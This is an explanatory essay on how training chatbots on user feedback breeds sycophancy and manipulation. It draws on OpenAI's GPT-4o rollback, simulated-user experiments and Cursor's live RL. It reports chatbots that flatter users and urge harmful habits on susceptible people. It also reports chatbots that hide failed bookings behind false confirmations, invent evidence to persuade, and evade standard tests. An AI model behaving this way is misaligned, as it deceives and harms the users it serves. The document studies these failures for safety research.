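On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised them excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", which the chatbot said had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

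OpenAI watched the reactions for two days. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident. In it, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a second account, which explained how it had made the update.

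OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

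### How a second reward can change the winner

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT three chapters of a first novel and asks whether to quit a job and write full time. A candid answer points out problems in the chapters and advises keeping the job for now. A flattering answer calls the book brilliant and recommends quitting. The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + w\, r_{\text{thumbs}}(x,y)$$

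where $w$ is the weight on the thumbs reward. Let the main reward be 1.0 for the candid answer and 0.6 for the flattering one, and the thumbs reward 0.2 and 0.9. The flattering answer wins when

$$w > \frac{1.0 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.2} \approx 0.57$$

At a weight of 0.4, the candid answer still wins. If another change, such as newer training data, raises the main reward's score for the flattering answer to 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.29, and the flattering answer wins at the same weight of 0.4.

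The table's last column shows how often the best policy would flatter this user, assuming the reference model gives both answers equal probability and the KL penalty strength is $\beta = 0.1$. All the numbers are invented.

| Training | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Flattering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Thumbs reward added | 1.08 | 0.96 | 23% |
| More lenient main reward | 1.00 | 0.80 | 12% |
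| Both changes | 1.08 | 1.16 | 69% |

This is one way changes that look harmless in separate tests can cause trouble together, as OpenAI believes happened. After either change alone, the model still gives the candid answer most of the time, but flattery becomes at least six times as common. A developer who measured flattery directly could therefore have noticed the problem before combining the changes.

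### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each of the changes may have played a part. To separate their effects, it would have needed an ablation, which means retraining the model several times and leaving out one change each time. OpenAI didn't publish an ablation or the weight it gave the thumbs reward, whereas Meta reported the results for each weight it tried for heart reactions.

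Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, give a firmer explanation. They report that the company's teams examined what had gone into the update and concluded that it gave too much weight to conversations users liked. The article doesn't describe the evidence for that conclusion.

The thumbs reward may not explain all of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included the March one. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain flattery in March. OpenAI's accounts leave some doubt about how new it was. The first mentions thumbs feedback as something OpenAI uses to teach its models in general, while the second describes the thumbs reward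 as an addition in this update. They could both be right if OpenAI had earlier used the feedback for something else, such as selecting examples. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary named after OpenAI's post, expresses surprise that OpenAI had apparently not used the data in this way before, after collecting it for a couple of years.

The March version's flattery matters because that version remained in use after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The withdrawn update was in general use for only about four days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

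Memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested something similar at Meta. They gave 14 models messages that invited agreement, and used a language model to check whether each answer endorsed a claim that should have been corrected or questioned. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised the rate, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. The profiles and messages were synthetic. The result makes memory a plausible contributor in April 2025 but does not establish how much it contributed.

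### Why the release tests let it through

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality on fixed sets of prompts. Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Employees who knew the Model Spec well tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

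The offline results were generally good, and the A/B test was favourable. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

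According to OpenAI, some of the people who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a clearer warning: the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions, and it released the model because users liked it. Willison considers this decision the biggest mistake in the affair.

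An A/B test can show that a new version caused better reactions, but not that its answers are better. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to test it. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery will do well in a test that counts approval. OpenAI also measured whether users returned daily, which it hadn't named as a training reward, but flattery can raise that too.

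Users also have trouble detecting flattery in a single conversation. The person who proposed the soggy cereal cafe knew the idea was bad, but someone with a sincere business plan usually can't tell whether the praise is deserved and doesn't see ChatGPT praising worse plans. After the release, people could compare the answers they got in public.

The A/B test may have predicted average reactions correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but they may not have been typical, and OpenAI gave no ratings from the days after the release. If most users still liked the model, OpenAI's error was to treat their reactions as sufficient evidence of quality.

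### Do people reward agreement?

Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of this bias among annotators. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects, but the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

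In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and one that agreed convincingly. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's false belief and couldn't look anything up, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could see through a persuasive falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

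Claude 2's preference model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it rated the sycophantic answer above a correction with an explanation 45 per cent of the time. Yet when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. This fits OpenAI's claim that a main reward signal can restrain sycophancy, even if that signal is somewhat biased towards agreement.

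The strongest evidence about how people react to advice on their own lives comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by comparing 11 language models with people, and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

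The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with sycophantic replies than with critical ones.

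| Outcome | Imagined conflict, replies varied in warmth | Imagined conflict, human or AI label | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. A developer running an A/B test would see the first two rows and count the sycophantic version as an improvement. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, so their feedback was sincere.

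The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. This had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer who only makes a chatbot sound less gushing would therefore leave most of the harm in place.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much users would favour a slightly more flattering model. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured the intention to return after a single session, and people don't always act on such intentions.

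### What is different about users

Annotators and users both reward agreement, so replacing one group with the other doesn't remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets to see where it is strongest. A language model rated how much each answer agreed with a claim the user made. The researchers then measured the bias as the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

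| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Many of the larger differences in agreeableness involved valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators' preferences don't simply teach models to flatter.

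The Chatbot Arena figures are more worrying for training on user signals, because its visitors are real users and they favoured agreement most where it can do the most harm. Someone who has treated a friend badly may want to hear that they did nothing wrong, while an annotator has less reason to care. But the datasets also differ in their models, requests and instructions, and the results include any group with more than 100 pairs. If the group with invalid moral claims was close to that minimum, its margin of error would be more than ten points.

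Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that people don't need a personal stake to prefer agreement. Participants who only imagined a conflict favoured the sycophantic replies at least as much as those who discussed their own in a live chat. The live chat differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a personal stake either. A better test would have users and annotators rate the same answers to the users' own questions.

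But developers have more control over annotators than over users. They can tell annotators to penalise unearned praise, give them time to check facts, or recruit different people. With users, they can only correct the ratings afterwards or balance them with another reward.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testing by hand and to let some users opt in to early testing. It did not promise to stop using thumbs feedback. In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

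GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward in training. This addresses the problem in the novel example, because a penalty on the flattering answer can outweigh the extra thumbs-up presses it gets.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as users' reactions to it. It didn't say whether the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, the model may have learned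 some of the grader's quirks, and the true improvement would be smaller.

OpenAI continued to use signals from users. In GPT-5, a router decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers. OpenAI continuously trains the router on which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. These signals affect which model answers, so they are less likely to encourage flattery than signals that reward the wording of an answer.

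Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI let users choose among personalities, including a friendly one. The company still had commercial reasons to favour a version that people return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

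In the same month, OpenAI reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. By August 2026, the safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), included tests of emotional reliance over long simulated conversations. It listed no separate test for sycophancy, and a test of emotional reliance wouldn't necessarily detect a chatbot that praises a bad business plan. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't use the report to compare these models with GPT-5 on flattery.

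The August 2026 report also describes a new disagreement between offline and online tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 per cent for the June version of the previous model to 90.1 per cent for the larger of the two new models. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI checked for bad responses in the online experiments and didn't rely on whether users were pleased. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and such failures are rare in normal use, so an online experiment needs a great many conversations to detect a change.

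OpenAI uses complaints more safely when it tests factual accuracy. It collects conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and has new models answer the same kinds of requests. A grading model with web access then checks the claims. In this test, the larger August model made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than its predecessor. Complaints only determine which conversations go into the test, so a model can't improve its score by pleasing users. However, the test misses errors that users didn't notice.

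## Simulated users and learned manipulation

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, partly because people could compare its answers in public. A chatbot that misled only a few users would be much harder to catch. The founding study of this risk, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

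### Training on single thumbs

Williams and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method designed for single answers labelled good or bad (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, *KTO*, 2024). It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

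Like DPO, KTO uses the change in an answer's probability since the reference model, but it compares this with a reference point instead of a second answer:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The loss for an answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{after a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

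where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples.

Suppose a user gives a recipe a thumbs-up. Before training, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero, and with a weight of 1 the loss is 0.5. Training then makes the recipe about 150 times as probable, so $r_\theta$ is 5. If $z_0$ has risen only to 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.43. If $z_0$ has also risen to 5, because the model has changed its answers in general, the loss is still 0.5. The loss therefore falls only if the model learns what was good about this particular answer.

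The weights help with lopsided data. If there are ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as much. This would suit chat logs, where complaints far outnumber praise. In their tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model still did better with KTO than with DPO after they discarded 90 per cent of the good answers. But they made most of the labels by splitting existing preference pairs, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of ratings from a live product.

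KTO also learns very little from an answer whose $r_\theta$ is far from the reference point, because the curve is almost flat there. This reduces the damage from mislabelled examples, since a thumbs-up on an answer the model has made extremely unlikely may well be a mistake. The flat curve doesn't help when users consistently reward the wrong thing.

### Four settings and what the models learned

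Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO. A typical round had 160 conversations per environment, which yielded ten of each. The newly trained chatbot held the next round of conversations, so the data stayed on-policy.

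The raters gave scores because language models were poor at imitating people who only occasionally press a button. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the chatbot, enough that none was repeated.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | Approval of the harmful habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
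| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or ignore the failure |
| Advice | Unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping medication | A good experience after taking the risk | To play down the dangers so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

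The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medicine from work and sell it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and described the theft as borrowing.

KTO can only reinforce answers that the chatbot happens to write, and outside the advice setting the original Llama almost never wrote harmful ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO responded to subtle differences between acceptable answers. If the slightly more approving of two answers gets a higher rating, the next round starts from a slightly more approving chatbot.

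The results also appeared with other models and another training method. Harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, had similar effects on Llama but worked more slowly and less reliably.

### When only 2 per cent of users are susceptible

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they mixed susceptible users with non-susceptible ones. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might supply. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

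Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a run with 10 per cent susceptible users, the researchers gave the chatbot two versions of a man who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and was tempted to start again. The versions differed only in his character traits. The chatbot urged the dependent version to take the drug and helped the open-minded version look for other ways to cope.

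A short calculation shows why so small a group can matter. Let $g$ be the share of susceptible users, and let $J_s$ and $J_o$ be the average ratings from susceptible users and from the others. The chatbot's overall average is

$$J = g\,J_s + (1-g)\,J_o$$

Suppose susceptible users rate harmful answers 8 and proper ones 4, while other users rate harmful answers 2 and proper ones 8. These ratings are invented, and $g$ is 0.02.

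| Policy | Susceptible users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper answers for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Harmful answers for everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Harmful answers only for susceptible users | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

If the chatbot can recognise the two groups, it can maximise $J_s$ and $J_o$ separately. The third policy is then the best for any $g$ above zero. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the standard objective applies it to each prompt separately. A small $g$ does slow learning, since only about three conversations in a batch of 160 would involve susceptible users. The average rating would rise by just 0.08, so a developer watching it would hardly notice the change.

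The share of users who are susceptible matters again when the chatbot is unsure whom it is talking to. With these ratings, a harmful answer gets a higher rating on average only if the chance that the user is susceptible exceeds 60 per cent. A chatbot with no information about users would therefore do best to answer everyone properly. A clue in the users' notes can change this. If the clue appears for 90 per cent of susceptible users and 1 per cent of the others, and 2 per cent of all users are susceptible, someone with the clue has a 65 per cent chance of being susceptible. The best policy is then to give harmful answers to everyone with the clue, although about a third of them are not susceptible. If only 1 per cent of users were susceptible, the chance would be 48 per cent and proper answers would be best for everyone.

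Williams and colleagues varied the clues a chatbot could use to identify susceptible users, who made up half of each population. When both groups began with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. In another test, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users faster than when notes in its memory described them as gullible, perhaps because that word initially made it more careful. Removing such words from a chatbot's memory would therefore not be enough to prevent targeting if other details were linked to the same ratings.

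Real services may have fewer susceptible users than these experiments. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Vulnerable people don't necessarily reward harmful advice, and people who aren't vulnerable may reward it. But even at a rate of one in 300, a million conversations would provide more than 3,000 examples.

### Safety data and filters

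Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. They used two datasets of comparisons, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and split each pair into a good and a bad example for KTO. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training set. A likely reason is that the safety examples concerned other requests and did not contradict what the chatbot was learning about its susceptible users.

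They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. One version of the filter used a general instruction, another used written principles, and a third used a five-point scale of harm. A fourth used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user who wanted to fly to Bali had mentioned being nervous about monkeys at the temples. The filtered chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and did not plan to mention that the flight search had failed. Users may never discover this kind of manipulation, whereas they discover a false confirmation when they have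 no ticket.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-style talk and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones left. In booking and advice, the judge missed many of the subtler cases, even though its instructions for booking stated that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error was deceptive.

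Manipulation is still hard for language models to recognise without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden goal, such as getting an airline customer to take a voucher instead of a larger refund. They then tested whether other models could identify replies that used a customer's personal situation as pressure. Judges given only instructions averaged at most 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Smaller classifiers trained for the task reached 79 per cent, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

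### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often didn't change, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original model. The tests contain quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences, but no notes about a gullible user, so they don't trigger the manipulative behaviour.

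Mixing in safety data improved the test scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful. A developer who relied on the tests could therefore conclude that the safety data had worked. Checking the chatbot's answers in the kinds of conversations used in training would be more informative, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to those conversations. The harmful behaviour also carried over to some new situations. For example, a chatbot trained only in the advice setting gave false confirmations in the booking setting.

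The researchers also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and the reasoning hardly ever changed the advice. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. The chatbot had not written such reasoning during training, which suggests that training on answers can also distort the reasons a model gives. However, written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers had pressed the chatbot in its instructions to keep questioning its own motives.

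### Objections to the simulation

The most serious objection is that no real person gave any of the ratings. The instructions for the simulated raters described what each user wanted. In the overspending conversations, for example, susceptible users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending. The experiment therefore assumes that some users reward harmful answers. It shows how training on their ratings affects the chatbot, but not how many such users exist.

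Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that people have many reasons to reward a bad answer. They may want approval, feel the harm only later, or be unable to see what the chatbot did. Some may deliberately try to corrupt it. In the booking setting, users don't have to be gullible, since anyone who can't see the error may believe a false confirmation.

The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. A booking tool that always fails is also unusual. The researchers say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it would be. The design is adequate for that purpose but less informative about commercial products, because the ratings were the only reward, while Meta and OpenAI combined user signals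 with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

### Newer models and real people

Later experiments have found related effects in newer models, mostly with simulated audiences. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes models trained on conversations with a mixture of ordinary and biased users. With supervised fine-tuning, making 10 per cent of the users biased raised the rate of deception from 26.9 to 30.5 per cent, and making half of them biased raised it to 33.5 per cent. Five times as many biased users thus produced less than twice the increase in deception. These are average rates, so they don't show whether the models treated biased users differently.

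In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences. With their stronger method, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while Llama's fell from 7.8 to 5.5.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one from before training and one from after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, so success with simulated customers carried over at least partly to real ones. But misrepresentation in these pitches had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, so false claims can explain very little of this preference.

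The effect was much larger in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026), which rewarded models directly for changing someone's mind. Two small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in historical criminal cases, and another model played the juror. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six after 100 training steps. They also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims may not have been deliberate.

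Wei and colleagues had more success with countermeasures than Williams and colleagues did. They told the models which persuasive strategies were acceptable, trained them on a small number of honest examples, and subtracted points for dishonest strategies. Combining the three balanced persuasion and honesty better than any one alone. False claims were fairly easy to identify because their cases came with a fixed list of evidence, which a judge of ordinary conversations wouldn't have.

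Recent models can also exploit vulnerability without being trained on user feedback. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 14 of the 15 models pursued the hidden goal. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. Twelve models used the customer's distress or lack of money to pursue the goal. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitative replies was 10.4 percentage points higher when the customer mentioned money trouble than when the customer said money was no problem. Distress raised the rate by 6.7 points. The other 14 models therefore already had the kind of behaviour that a badly chosen reward could strengthen.

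An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, suggests that people's ratings wouldn't necessarily prevent learned manipulation. GPT-4o advised participants while following a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings.

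### Gaming users and gaming annotators

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can be fooled too, citing a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right. They still expect users to be easier to manipulate, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer but may know a good deal about its user.

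A model trained on annotators' ratings is normally like the chatbot without clues in the calculation above. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, such as sounding confident, but it can't use a trick only on the few who would fall for it. If most annotators penalise harmful advice, giving that advice lowers the average rating. A model trained on conversations with users can avoid the penalty by giving the advice only to those who reward it.

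The difference is smaller when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, as they did for HH-RLHF, because their messages can reveal something about them. It is larger when a chatbot has a memory or a persona in its prompt, as in Meta's RLHI. Williams and colleagues warn that a user could then train a model, even by accident, to behave harmfully only when given that user's profile.

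## Updating a live assistant every few hours: Cursor's Composer

Williams and colleagues retrained their chatbots after every round of conversations with simulated users. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool of the same name, has done something similar with real users. Its assistant, Composer, takes requests in ordinary language, then searches a codebase, edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

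Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

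$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best to show nothing when the chance is below 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The benefit was almost entirely that Tab interrupted them less.

### From a user's response to a new version

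For each Composer update, software in the editor records how users respond to the assistant's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's parameters. It then runs automatic tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and deploys it if the results are good.

One of these tests is CursorBench, which the Cursor Research Team describes in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task has a description of only 390 characters but requires changes to 181 lines of code.

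For a coding assistant, the main alternative to live feedback is simulation rather than annotation. The model works in copies of real coding environments, where programs or judge models can score the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real users removes a source of error. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gives another reason in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there than in production.

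But live training can't replace simulation. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad assistant, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore first uses simulation to teach the model to reason and use tools.

### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Cursor trained Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$:

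$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (such as the state of the user's code), $a$ is the model's action, and $R$ is the reward. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction that makes the action more probable. The average must be taken over actions by the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Each update changes that policy, so data collected before the update no longer match it exactly.

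Suppose users dislike long explanations, and the current version writes one in half its answers. After an update, it writes one in only a tenth. The old data still contain complaints about half the answers, so training on those data again would keep pushing the model towards brevity, perhaps until it left out explanations that users needed. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy data make this kind of over-optimisation more likely. The five-hour cycle keeps Composer's data fully or almost fully on-policy, unlike WildChat's logged answers.

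Even fresh data are noisy, because a real user's request normally gets only one attempt. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task's difficulty can't explain why the other four failed. But when a real user undoes an edit, the model may have made a mistake, the task may have been unusually hard, or the user may have changed plans. These differences average out only over many conversations, and halving the random error takes four times as much data, so each update needs a large batch.

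Cassano calls live training "pretty inefficient" for now. Cursor has to make very large updates, and its processors sit idle for long periods because the next update needs data from the newest version of the model.

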